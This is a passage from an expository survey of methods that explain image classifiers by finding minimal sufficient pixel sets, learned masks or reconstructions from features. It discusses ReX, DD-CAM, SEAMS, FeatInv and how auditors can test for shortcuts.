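The same adding-back step works with any heatmap, so it can be used to compare rankings. With ResNet50 and ImageNet photographs, restoring the label took an average of 3.3% of the pixels in ReX's order, 4.9% in Grad-CAM's, 6.5% in LIME's and 10.3% in RISE's. With a vision transformer, the figures were 16.9% for ReX, 22.5% for LIME and 62.8% for Grad-CAM. The comparison favors ReX because ReX builds its ranking by testing whether a region keeps the label, and Grad-CAM's poor result on the transformer may partly reflect the choice of layer. Still, the results show that a heatmap's brightest pixels can be a poor guide to which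 pixels are enough to keep the label.

### Beam search and delta debugging

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) made the problem smaller by dividing each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. Their beam search builds up sets of patches, guided by an ordinary heatmap. In the widest version, it starts with the 15 patches that are brightest on the heatmap, each as its own set. It extends each set in 15 ways, using the brightest patches not yet in it, runs the classifier on all 225 results and keeps the best 15. It repeats this until the sets score at least 90% of the whole photograph's score.

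In tests of a VGG network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, beam search found a sufficient set of at most 10 patches, a fifth of the photograph, for about 80% of the images. Adding patches in the order of a Grad-CAM heatmap found one for only about half. Beam search still depends on the heatmap, because it never tries patches that the heatmap ranks low.

Shitole and colleagues present the results as a structured attention graph. Each minimal set appears at the top as a small picture with its score. Lines lead down from it to copies with one patch removed, then to copies with another removed. A reader can see how much the score drops when a patch is removed from a particular combination, which a heatmap cannot show.

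Delta debugging is a software testing method for reducing an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) uses it to reduce a network's internal units to a smaller set that keeps the same top label. The units are feature maps in a CNN and patch tokens in a vision transformer, and the method hides a unit by setting its values to zero.

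Suppose there are eight units and only units 2 and 4 are needed to keep the label. The program splits the units into two halves. Hiding units 1 to 4 changes the label, but hiding 5 to 8 does not, so it discards 5 to 8. It then halves the remaining four, but hiding either half changes the label, so it tries single units and discards unit 1. Another round of halves and single units removes unit 3, and a last check shows that both 2 and 4 have to stay. The search takes 11 tests, while backward selection would take 36. It saves the most tests when most units are unnecessary and the program can discard them in large groups.

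For networks such as ResNet50, in which each feature map contributes separately to the logits, DD-CAM uses a shortcut and tests each unit only once. The resulting set can include a unit that could be removed without changing the label, although Khadka and colleagues state that no such unit remains. Suppose three units add 0.6, 1.0 and −1.1 to the label's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 0.5. Hiding either the first or the second unit would make the lead negative, so DD-CAM keeps both. It discards the third, which raises the lead to 1.6. The first unit is now unnecessary, since the second alone gives a lead of 1.0, but DD-CAM does not test it again.

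DD-CAM's final picture is a heatmap made from the surviving units, not a set of pixels sufficient to keep the label. Each feature map covers the whole image, so discarding one removes a kind of pattern everywhere rather than hiding a region. In a transformer, DD-CAM removes patch tokens just before the last block but always keeps the class token. By then, the class token has taken in information from every patch, including those left dark in the heatmap.

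DD-CAM took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds on average to make one picture, while Grad-CAM took a few hundredths of a second at most. On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's highlighted areas matched radiologists' boxes better than those of the other methods tested. The overlap, as a share of the combined area, was 0.26 for DD-CAM and 0.18 for the next best method. This makes the pictures more plausible, but if a classifier relied on something outside the boxes, its picture should disagree with them.

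### What "approximately minimal" guarantees

One run of the classifier can prove that a set of pixels is not minimal, by showing that a smaller set inside it keeps the label. Proving that the set is minimal requires ruling out every smaller set inside it, and a set of only 100 pixels has about $10^{30}$ subsets.

Chockler and colleagues prove that testing whether a set of pixels is minimal is hard for classifiers in general. Their proof starts from a logical formula with true-or-false variables and treats each variable as a pixel, with "true" meaning visible. They construct a classifier that keeps the label when exactly one of two conditions holds: the formula is true, or all the pixels are visible. If no combination of values makes the formula true, only the complete photograph keeps the label, so it is a minimal set. If some combination does, either a smaller set keeps the label or the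 complete photograph loses it, so it is not minimal. A fast test for minimality would therefore also be a fast test for whether a formula can ever be true, and no one knows of such a test.

The problem is co-NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would prove that P equals NP. (In the preprint, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025) had placed it in DP, a harder class.) The result concerns the worst possible classifier, so it does not rule out quick answers for particular photographs. But it is too much to claim that a tool can guarantee exact minimality for every network and image in a few seconds.

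Backward selection has a weaker guarantee, that removing any single pixel from the set would drop the score below the threshold. Software testers call such a set 1-minimal. At each step, the program hides the pixel whose loss lowers the score least. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the score first reaches the threshold, so the score was too low without the last restored pixel. Removing any other pixel from the set would leave a score at least as low, because the program chose to hide the last restored pixel as the least damaging loss. Full delta debugging gives the same guarantee for internal units by testing the removal of each remaining unit before it stops.

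A 1-minimal set can still contain a smaller sufficient one. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and four pixels a, b, c and d together score 0.95. Removing either c or d lowers the score to 0.5, and removing either a or b lowers it further, so the set is 1-minimal. But a and b alone might score 0.92 if c and d matter only because each cancels a harmful effect of the other. Backward selection would find this pair because it continues past the drop to 0.5. Delta debugging would return all four pixels unless c and d happened to fall into the same half.

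This could not happen in a monotonic classifier, where revealing more of the photograph never loses the label. If a and b were enough, a, b and c would be too, so d could have been removed by itself. Real image classifiers are not monotonic. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a set of pixels that ResNet50 labels "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number) changes the label to "eft", a young newt, although the complete photograph is labelled "ladybug".

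| Method | What it removes or adds | When it stops | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | single pixels | score reaches a fixed threshold | sufficient, and no single pixel can go |
| Batched Gradient SIS | batches of pixels | score reaches a fixed threshold | sufficient |
| ReX | regions, then ranked pixels | top label returns | sufficient |
| Beam search | patches on a 7 by 7 grid | 90% of the original score | sufficient |
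| DD-CAM, full search | feature maps or tokens | no unit can go without changing the top label | sufficient inside the network, and no single unit can go |

For the three methods in the middle, "approximately minimal" describes how small the sets usually are, but it doesn't limit how many unnecessary pixels they may contain. An auditor who needs a stronger guarantee can try removing each pixel or patch from the finished set, repeating until none can be removed without changing the label. For a set covering 3% of a photograph, one pass over the pixels takes about 1,500 runs of the classifier.

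### A share of the score or the top label

Methods also differ on when a set is good enough. ReX and DD-CAM stop when the label has the highest score. Structured attention graphs require 90% of the original score, and SIS uses a fixed threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.99.

A set of pixels can restore the original top label with a very low score, because ImageNet has 1,000 labels and the highest score may be only a few per cent. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a score of 0.6. A tiny set of its pixels restores the label, but with a score of only 0.04. They think such explanations may be low in quality, so they require a set to restore both the label and a chosen share $\delta$ of the original score. Chockler also co-wrote the ReX paper, so this is partly a revision by the same group.

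The choice of rule can change what an auditor concludes about the fox. The grass alone scores 0.45 and the body alone 0.40. If no other label scores above 0.30 in either case, each is a sufficient set under the top-label rule, and the report would include a picture of bare grass labelled "fox". If the rule instead requires 90% of the original 0.95 score, the grass is sufficient only together with the body.

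Requiring the pixels to keep a share of the original score does not guarantee that the label ranks first. If the original score is 0.46, as it is for the ladybug, 90% of it is 0.41, and another label could get 0.5. With a fixed threshold, which images reach it depends on how the network scales its probabilities. Carter, Jain and colleagues recalibrated a VGG16 network by dividing its logits by a constant, which never changes the top label. The number of CIFAR-10 test images with a score of at least 0.99 fell from 9,048 out of 10,000 to 23. The average set grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the image, although the two averages come from very different groups of images.

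Checking only that the top label stays the same is the natural rule for predicting what a deployed product will do, since the product acts on the label, and it may be the only rule available. The score matters more for judging how strongly a suspected cue supports a label. A ruler that restores "malignant" with 90% of the original score is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than one that makes "malignant" the top label with a score of 0.04 because hundreds of other labels score even lower. Reports should state the rule and the score of the finished set, because without them a set containing 3% of the pixels in one paper can't be compared with a set containing 20% in another.

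### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler call a set complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and contains no smaller set that is both. The fox has two complete sets:

| Set | Score with only this set visible | Score with only this set hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | at least 0.91 | 0.90 | sufficient |
| Body and grass | 0.90 | at least 0.91 | sufficient |
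| Face and body | at least 0.91 | 0.45 | complete |
| Face and grass | at least 0.91 | 0.40 | complete |

A set can also be necessary without being sufficient, like either input of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which cannot produce the output by itself.

Hiding a complete set also shows which label the rest of the photograph supports. When Kelly and Chockler removed the complete set from the washbasin photograph, ResNet50 labelled what remained "toilet seat". Removing the muzzle from a photograph of a colobus monkey changed the label to "guenon", another monkey, which suggests that the network used the muzzle to tell the two apart and the rest of the animal to recognise a monkey.

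Across three networks and three collections of photographs, ReX needed an average of about 4% of the pixels to restore the label, and about 53% to find a complete set, which has the same score as the original photograph. Some of the added pixels lower the score. For example, the washbasin's complete set scored 0.757, and the search had to add pixels that brought the "washbasin" score down to 0.6.

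In a monotonic classifier, a necessary set includes part of every sufficient set, because any sufficient set left untouched would keep the label. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a ruler might hide the ruler and find that the label stays the same. The ruler may still be sufficient on its own, because the lesion may be another sufficient set that keeps the label when the ruler is hidden.

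### How many sufficient sets one image has

The fox has two minimal sets that share no region, and real photographs often have several. Chockler and colleagues extracted four from one photograph of a starfish, each around a different peak in ReX's map. In the bus photograph, the rear tyre alone is enough to keep the label, and so is the front tyre with a small piece of the rear one.

Shitole and colleagues made the largest count, using the ImageNet validation images and their grid of 49 patches. Their paper states that an image has about two sufficient sets if the sets may not overlap and about five if they may share one patch. But two tables in the paper contradict each other. The results for the widest beam search are:

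| Overlap allowed | Average number of sets | Most common number | Images with exactly one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 2 | 79% |
| One patch | 4.51 | 3 | 59% |

The claim that a typical image has two sets is uncertain, because if 79% of images had exactly one set, the most common number would be one. The paper does not explain this discrepancy. Even by the more cautious figures, 18% of images have two to four sets with no overlap, so multiple sets are not rare.

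The true numbers could be higher than those in either table. Beam search reports only the sets it finds, and when Shitole and colleagues widened the beam from 3 sets to 15, the average number of non-overlapping sets rose from 1.72 to 1.87. A coarse grid also hides alternatives, because two separate groups of pixels inside one patch count as the same set.

A single minimal set of pixels therefore cannot rule out a shortcut. If the search stopped after finding the fox's face, the result would look reassuring, but searching again with the face masked would show that the body and grass are enough to keep the label. Repeating the search until the rest of the photograph no longer keeps the label takes more computing time, but it can reveal shortcuts that the first search missed.

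## Learning a mask or rebuilding an image that preserves the model's response

Discrete searches such as ReX and backward selection decide what to hide one pixel, batch or region at a time. A program can also adjust the whole mask at once, much as training adjusts a network's weights. It computes how a small change in each mask value would affect an objective, changes all the values slightly to improve it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times while the classifier stays fixed. This requires gradients from the classifier, so it doesn't work on a product that returns only a label. The choice of objective also determines much of what the finished picture shows.

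### Deletion and preservation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, introduced this approach with two objectives. Their mask $m$ gives each pixel $u$ a value between 1 (fully visible) and 0 (fully replaced by the fill). If $x_m$ is the masked picture and $f_c$ the class score, the objectives are

$$\text{deletion: } \min_m\ \lambda\sum_u (1-m_u) + f_c(x_m) \qquad\quad \text{preservation: } \min_m\ \lambda\sum_u m_u - f_c(x_m)$$

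Deletion minimises the class score plus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each hidden pixel, so it favours the smallest region that makes the classifier lose the label when hidden. Preservation favours the smallest region that is enough to keep the label, because it maximises the score minus a penalty for each visible pixel.

Preservation and deletion can give different pictures of the same decision. Suppose the fox's four regions are the only units, each either visible or hidden, and $\lambda$ is 0.1 per region. Preservation keeps only the face, for a total of −0.81 or lower, while keeping the body and grass would give −0.70. Deletion hides the face, body and grass, for a total of 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.32. Hiding only the face and grass would give 0.60, and hiding nothing would give 0.95. An auditor checking the grass would see it only in the deletion picture.

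The example also shows how a gradual search can get stuck. Starting from the full photograph, hiding the face alone makes the deletion total worse, from 0.95 to 1.00. Hiding the face helps only when something else is hidden too. Fong and Vedaldi instead start from the smallest circle in the middle of the picture that removes 99% of the score, then run 300 steps.

One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks exposed a possible shortcut in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. In a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask covered a spoon but not the jar of sauce. When they hid each object by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar did, which is good evidence that the classifier relied more on the spoon in this one photograph. They suggested that spoons appear with the label more often than jars do in the training data, but this is a guess because they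 looked through only some of the images.

### Why the mask has to be smooth

Without further restrictions, the optimisation tends to produce masks that confuse the network instead of hiding the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, a mask meant to hide a cup added swirls along its rim. In another, the mask left a pole visible and added sharp marks to the sky. In both cases, the network no longer predicted the original label. A mask with one free value per pixel has about 50,000 values to adjust, enough to form a pattern that confuses the network. Such a pattern is evidence of the network's weaknesses but gives very little information about which parts of an ordinary photograph the network uses.

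To make such patterns harder to produce, Fong and Vedaldi optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it eightfold. They shifted the picture by a few random pixels at each step, so that a pattern depending on exact positions would fail. They also added a penalty on total variation, which in its simplest form is the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values. A visible square of 10 by 10 pixels has a total variation of 40, one for each unit of its border, while a hundred isolated pixels have 400, so the penalty favours compact shapes. Finally, they preferred a blur as the fill, because a constant colour or noise makes it easier to create sharp contrasts.

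Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their masks failed to pick out very small objects, and they blamed the penalties that made the masks smooth. A smooth mask might also miss a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, so an auditor should not treat the tag's absence from the mask as evidence that the model ignores it.

### Fixing the area in advance

The method also leaves the user with two weights to choose, one for area and one for smoothness, and different choices give different masks of the same photograph. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so nobody can say what a given balance means. They fix the visible area $a$ and search only for the best mask of that size, then take the smallest area that reaches a required score $\tau$:

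$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \text{ smooth},\ \text{area}(m)=a} f_c(x_m), \qquad a^* = \min\{a : f_c(x_{m_a}) \ge \tau\}$$

To hold the area fixed, the program sorts the mask values and penalises any difference from the sorted values of a mask with exactly that area. With ten pixels and an area of 20%, the target list is eight zeros followed by two ones. The program builds the mask out of soft-edged discs, which keeps it smooth without a separate penalty. The standard version tries six areas, from 5% to 80% of the picture, and sets $\tau$ to the original score.

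Fong and colleagues conclude that no smaller mask would reach the required score. That holds only for masks as smooth as theirs, among the areas they tried, and only if the optimisation found the best mask of each size, which gradient steps cannot guarantee. They also checked whether a larger visible area always scored at least as high as a smaller one, and it did for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. But they compared only areas below the smallest sufficient one. If 10% of the picture was enough, only the 5% mask was left, so there was nothing to compare it with and the image passed automatically. A larger area can score lower, as in their porcupine example, where about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole.

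### Few wavelets instead of few pixels

A region is not always the right unit. The stripes on a sweater and the sweater's colour occupy the same pixels, and a pixel mask has to keep both or neither. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, get around this by treating an explanation as a form of lossy compression. In compression, the rate is how much of the data one keeps and the distortion is the resulting error. Their explanation keeps as little as possible of the photograph while distorting the classifier's output as little as possible:

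$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^k}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[d\big(f(x),\, f(T^{-1}(s\odot h + (1-s)\odot v))\big)\Big] + \lambda\|s\|_1$$

Here $h = T(x)$ is a list of $k$ numbers that describes the photograph, and $s$ is a mask on that list. Random noise $v$ replaces the masked numbers, $T^{-1}$ turns the result back into a picture, and $d$ measures the change in the output. If $h$ is the list of pixels, $s$ is another pixel mask. In CartoonX, $h$ is a list of wavelet coefficients, each of which describes how brightness varies at one place and one scale.

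In the simplest wavelet system, a row of four pixels with brightness values 8, 8, 2, 2 becomes an average of 5, a coarse difference of 3 between the left and right halves, and two fine differences of 0, so two nonzero numbers describe the row. The values 8, 2, 8, 2 also average 5, but the coarse difference is 0 and both fine differences are 3, so describing the row takes three nonzero numbers. The gap is much wider in a real photograph, where a few coarse coefficients can describe a whole sky, while a striped sweater requires a great many fine ones.

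A penalty on the number of coefficients therefore falls more heavily on detail than on smooth areas, so CartoonX should keep the detail that matters to the classifier and blur the rest. In a photograph labelled "sports car", the car stayed sharp while an SUV and some dogs were blurred. A network had labelled another photograph, of a man holding a dog, "diaper", and the CartoonX picture looked like a man holding a baby. Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network associates diapers with babies and babies with that pose. This is plausible, but it relies on people seeing a baby in a simplified picture. Changing the man's pose would have been a better test.

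Two properties of these pictures can mislead an auditor. CartoonX displays its result in greyscale, so a colour cue, such as the coloured patches in the ISIC skin images, would be hard to recognise. Smooth areas also add little to the penalty, so some may remain although the classifier doesn't need them. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) criticises CartoonX for these blurry leftovers and introduces a successor, ShearletX, which adds a penalty on the total brightness that remains. ShearletX also replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated and point in different directions, so fewer of them can describe an edge. The paper proves that masking shearlets cannot create an edge that the original lacks, at least for idealised images of unlimited resolution. This deals with the problem of the swirls on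 the cup without forcing the mask to be smooth.

### Activation matching

All these objectives look only at the classifier's output. In September 2025, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, proposed that the masked picture should also produce the same numbers inside the network. A small second network, an autoencoder, takes in the photograph and outputs a mask of zeros and ones, and the hidden pixels turn black. The program trains the autoencoder to keep a weighted sum of seven terms low:

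| Term | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| Activation matching | internal activations differ from those of the original |
| Divergence | the probabilities of all labels differ from the original ones |
| Cross-entropy | the original top label gets a low probability |
| Area | many pixels stay visible |
| Binarisation | mask values lie between 0 and 1 |
| Total variation | the visible pixels form scattered or ragged shapes |
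| Robustness | the label gets a low probability when random content replaces the hidden pixels |

The activation term adds up the differences in activations over several layers. It is $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d(\phi_\ell(x), \phi_\ell(e))$, where $\phi_\ell$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$, $e$ is the masked picture, and the weights $\alpha_\ell$ set how much each layer counts. The binarisation term adds up $m - m^2$, which is zero for a mask value $m$ of 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5.

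When the mask was learned by matching ResNet-18's response at five layers, about 2% of the pixels in a photograph of an otter were enough to keep the label. These pixels mostly covered parts of the face and the texture of the fur. In a photograph with several otters, the mask kept pixels on each one. The masks also helped explain some errors. When the classifier labelled a photograph of a wooden toilet seat "paint brush", the mask kept almost nothing except a decorative print on the seat.

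The internal activations probably do not stay the same in such cases, despite the method's name. A picture with 98% of its pixels black differs from the original in nearly every part of the early layers, and Suhail and colleagues gave the area term a heavy weight. For a photograph of an Entlebucher dog, the mask kept 5% of the pixels, and the label's probability rose from 0.26 to 0.53, although the divergence term penalises any such change. The longer follow-up, *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), confirms that the terms conflict. With only the matching terms, the mask covered nearly the whole picture. Neither paper measures how closely the activations match once the area penalty is applied.

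*EXP-CAM* extends the method to five ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer, and trains a new autoencoder from scratch for every photograph. The weights on the loss terms also change between photographs: the area term has a weight of 5.3 for a jackfruit and 80 for a window shade, on different networks. Suhail and colleagues present this as control over how small the explanation gets, but readers can't compare the sizes of two masks without knowing the weights used for each.

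The weights matter most for Suhail and colleagues' one example of a shortcut. At one setting, the mask for a photograph of a dog also kept the leash, which they attribute to a bias in the training data, where dogs often wear leashes. The activation term could also explain this, because it rewards keeping anything that changes the internal activations, and a leash can do that without affecting the label. Removing the leash from the photograph and checking the score for the dog's label would help distinguish between these explanations.

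### SEAMS

SEAMS, from July 2026, has fewer terms to balance. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, let the program learn how large the mask should be along with the mask itself. Every pixel has an unrestricted number $\ell$, and three steps turn these numbers into a mask:

$$u = \log(1+e^{\ell}), \qquad \bar u = \alpha\,\frac{u}{\mathrm{mean}(u)}, \qquad M = \mathrm{clip}(\bar u, 0, 1)$$

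The first step makes the numbers positive, the second scales them so their average equals the budget $\alpha$, and the third caps them at 1. Suppose four pixels have $u$ values of 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.5. The average of $u$ is 2, so the scaled values are 1.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the mask is 1, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125. If the first pixel's number grows, its mask value stays at 1 but the others shrink, because all four share one budget. This drives most values close to 0 or 1, so SEAMS needs no binarisation term.

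The fill is a mixture of two pictures, both made from the photograph itself. The distractor is a badly distorted copy, which the program rotates, swirls, recolours and partly covers with grey rectangles. The other is a heavy blur. Each pixel of the composite is

$$\tilde x = M\,x + M''\,x_{\text{dist}} + N\,x_{\text{blur}}, \qquad M'' = \min(1-M,\alpha), \qquad N = 1 - M - M''$$

The distractor is there to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. The blur keeps the rough layout of the scene and avoids the artefacts that large blank areas cause. For a target output $g$, such as the probability of a label, the program minimises

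$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal A}\big[\|g(\mathcal A(\tilde x)) - g(x)\|^2\big] + \lambda_\alpha\,\alpha$$

where $\mathcal A$ crops, turns, flips or recolours the composite at random, so that the mask has to work under small changes too. The weight $\lambda_\alpha$ is always 2 and the budget starts at 0.25. The full version takes 2,000 steps, with four new distractors at each step.

The loss penalizes small drops in the score only lightly. If the label's probability falls by 0.1, the squared error is 0.01, and cutting the budget by half a percentage point offsets it. Offsetting a drop of 0.3 takes a cut of 4.5 points. SEAMS also has no threshold, so the finished mask may not keep the label, and an auditor has to check that separately.

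The fill matters a great deal. When SEAMS preserves a label's probability, the budget averages about 1.7% for a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16. Since the distractor's share of a hidden pixel can't exceed $\alpha$, a fully hidden pixel is then about 98% blur, and the classifier receives a few sharp pixels on a blurred version of the same photograph. On ten images, Trędowicz and colleagues measured an average label probability of 0.934 with the blur and 0.682 with plain grey in its place. For a spaniel, the probability fell from 0.932 to 0.341. They describe the masks as sufficient together with the composite. That qualification is important because, on the fox photograph, a blurred green area would remain where the grass was, so SEAMS could leave the grass out of the mask even if the classifier needed it.

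### How SEAMS performs

Trędowicz and colleagues first used insertion and deletion tests. Insertion starts with a grey picture and reveals pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest, while deletion hides them in the same order. The label's average probability should be high during insertion and low during deletion. On ViT-S/16, the scores were 0.822 for insertion and 0.257 for deletion. They then compared SEAMS with nine other methods on a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, using further tests, some of which fill hidden pixels with estimates from visible neighbours instead of a single colour. The strongest competitors in this comparison, DAVE, LeGrad and C-LRP, all produce heatmaps.

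| Test on ViT-B/16 | Better if | SEAMS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the lowest-ranked pixels first, average-colour fill | higher | 68.1 | 61.9 (DAVE) |
| Keep only the top 10%, estimate the rest | higher | 74.2 | 56.4 (DAVE) |
| Hide the highest-ranked pixels first, estimate the rest | lower | 39.7 | 23.2 (LeGrad and C-LRP) |

SEAMS ranks first when the test measures whether a few pixels are enough for the classifier to keep its label, which is what SEAMS optimises. It ranks fourth when the test measures whether removing its top pixels makes the classifier lose the label. This would be expected if many photographs contain several sets of pixels that are each enough for the label. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS marks only one or a few, and hiding those leaves plenty of fruit for the classifier to recognise.

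The large lead in the second row also calls for some caution. In a separate check on ViT-S/16, keeping SEAMS's top 10% of pixels preserved a probability of 58.8% on average, but keeping a random 10%, scattered evenly, preserved 51.6%. Estimating the missing pixels from scattered neighbours more or less restores the photograph, so this test inflates the score of any map that spreads its pixels out. Integrated Gradients reached 28.3%, lower than the random pixels. SEAMS is also slow, taking 49 seconds per picture in these comparisons.

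Repeated runs on the same network gave similar masks, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 over five random seeds. Masks for ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33, and Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. This is reasonable but goes a little beyond the data, because every run starts from the same uniform mask and the seeds change only the distractors, blurs and random crops. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out other sufficient sets that a different starting mask would reach. If both networks could use either a fox's face or its body, the optimisation might still select the face for one network and the body for the other.

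They also compared masks for a trained network with masks for the same network with random weights. The masks overlapped by only 4% of their combined area, so SEAMS does more than trace the edges in the photograph.

### A label, an embedding or patch tokens

The target $g$ can be a label's probability, the embedding (the list of numbers that summarises the whole image just before the last step), or the full set of patch tokens. SEAMS gives different masks of the same photograph for different targets, because many changes to a photograph alter one of these outputs but not another.

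The arithmetic of the last step explains why. Suppose a skin classifier has an embedding of 384 features and two labels. Its probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, which is one weighted sum of the 384 features. The embedding can change in 383 independent directions without affecting that sum. If one feature responds to hair on the skin and has the same weight for both labels, a mask that preserves the embedding has to keep the hair, while a mask that preserves the label can drop it. Patch tokens are stricter still, because they also record roughly where things are. In the averages over ten images for ViT-S/16, the differences look like this:

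| What stays the same | How many numbers | Budget | Match with the original, using the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 1 | 1.7% | probability 0.934 |
| Embedding | 384 | 8.6% | similarity 0.918 |
| Patch tokens | 75,264 | 6.3% | similarity 0.689 |

A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match in direction. The budget is smaller for patch tokens than for the embedding, but the match is also much worse, so the smaller budget does not mean that the tokens are easier to preserve. The squared errors for the three targets are on different scales, but the penalty on the budget is the same for all three.

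For a photograph of an ice-cream sundae, the network gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for "ice cream" covered part of the white scoop, with a budget of 1.6%, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" covered part of the brown drizzle, with a budget of 1.4%. The embedding mask spread over both, with a budget of 10.5%. An auditor asking whether a ruler supports "malignant" should preserve the score for "malignant", because an embedding mask that includes the ruler shows only that the ruler affects the embedding.

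### Rebuilding an image from features

Instead of asking which pixels preserve the network's internal numbers, one can discard the photograph and try to rebuild it from those numbers. The earliest methods adjust the pixels of a new image $x'$ to minimise

$$\min_{x'}\ \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|^2 + R(x')$$

The term $R$ penalises unnatural images, because very different images, some of them looking like noise, can produce nearly the same features. It plays the same role as the smoothness penalty on a mask. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, credit Mahendran and Vedaldi with this approach for convolutional networks and note that it is slow. Dosovitskiy and Brox then trained a second network, a decoder, to turn features into an image in a single pass.

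Allakhverdov and colleagues built a decoder of this kind for vision transformers used as general-purpose image encoders, which produce features but no labels. One such encoder turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 cells with 768 numbers each. The grid holds 150,528 numbers, as many as the picture itself with three colour values per pixel, so it has room for a lot of detail. They trained the decoder on 115,000 photographs to minimise the squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones.

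When a reconstruction is trained with squared error, blur and dull colours hint that the features have lost information. Suppose the features don't indicate whether a ball was black (0) or white (255), and both are equally likely. The guess with the lowest expected error is then a grey of 127.5. But if nearly all the balls in the training photographs were white, the best guess would be close to white, and the reconstructed ball would look clearly white even though the features contain no information about its colour.

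*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) produces much sharper pictures. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The generator stays fixed. An added network takes the classifier's last feature map as input, a grid of 7 by 7 cells in ResNet50, and steers the generator at every step. Training this network on ImageNet photographs and their feature maps takes about two days or more on two graphics cards for each classifier. Because the starting noise is random, one feature map can lead to many different pictures.

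Neukirch and colleagues fed 10,000 reconstructions back into the classifiers. The reconstruction got the same top label as the original photograph in 63% of cases for ResNet50, 76% for ConvNeXt and 81% for SwinV2, a vision transformer. Averaging each feature map over the grid before giving it to the generator lowered these rates to 18–23%, so the positions of the features matter a lot.

These label-agreement figures are weak evidence that a reconstruction shows what the classifier took from a particular photograph. In another experiment, they gave the generator no feature map, only a text prompt naming the label and its wider category, and the classifiers still assigned the intended label to 68%, 71% and 72% of the resulting pictures. ResNet50 assigned the intended label less often to pictures made from features than to pictures made from the prompt alone. The similarity between the original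 and rebuilt feature maps is more informative. Its median was 0.40 for ResNet50, 0.61 for ConvNeXt and 0.57 for SwinV2.

### Is the detail from the classifier or the generator?

If FeatInv rebuilds the fox photograph with grass in it, the feature map may contain the grass, or it may contain only the fox and the generator may have added grass because foxes in photographs usually stand on it. The steering network and the classifier both learn from ImageNet. If wolves in the training photographs tend to have snow behind them, the generator can learn that as easily as the classifier can, and the reconstruction could show a "shortcut" that exists only in the generator.

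FeatInv's results show signs of such additions. When Neukirch and colleagues used artworks instead of photographs, the reconstructions stayed fairly close to the originals in content but differed more in style than reconstructions of photographs did. When they raised the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the text prompt steers the generator, colours became more saturated and shapes more distorted, although the feature map was the same.

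The easiest check is to rebuild the picture several times with different starting noise. If the grass turns into sand or gravel in some of the pictures, the features don't determine it. If the grass appears every time, the features may determine it, or the generator may tend to add grass regardless.

An auditor can edit the original photograph to test whether the grass in a rebuilt image comes from the features or the generator. The auditor replaces the grass with sand, computes the new feature map and rebuilds both versions with the same starting noise. If the second picture shows sand, that information must have come through the features, since nothing else changed. If it still shows grass, the generator is supplying it, though the features may contain some trace of the sand that the generator does not use. The auditor can determine whether they do by comparing the two feature maps, without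 using the generator.

A third option is to go back to adjusting pixels, without a pretrained generator. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) did this for 64 ImageNet photographs, using at most the structure of an untrained network to discourage noisy images. The resulting images may be less attractive, but they are better evidence about the features because what they show cannot come from a generator's training photographs.

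### Does the detail affect the decision?

Even a detail that certainly comes from the features may have no influence on the label. The skin classifier's 384 features can clearly record the hair in a photograph even if the classifier gives it no weight. The middle layers of a network seem to contain a great deal of surplus detail. Onoo and colleagues added so much noise to VGG19's features that their correlation with the original features dropped to 0.3, and still recovered the photographs accurately from the lower and middle layers. A program that searches for the original image can use all this redundancy, but the classifier's later layers may not.

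The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a detail is to change that detail in the original photograph, not the reconstruction, and measure how the class score changes. This works for a ruler or a patch of grass, but it is harder for something that affects the whole image, such as the contrast of a particular scanner.

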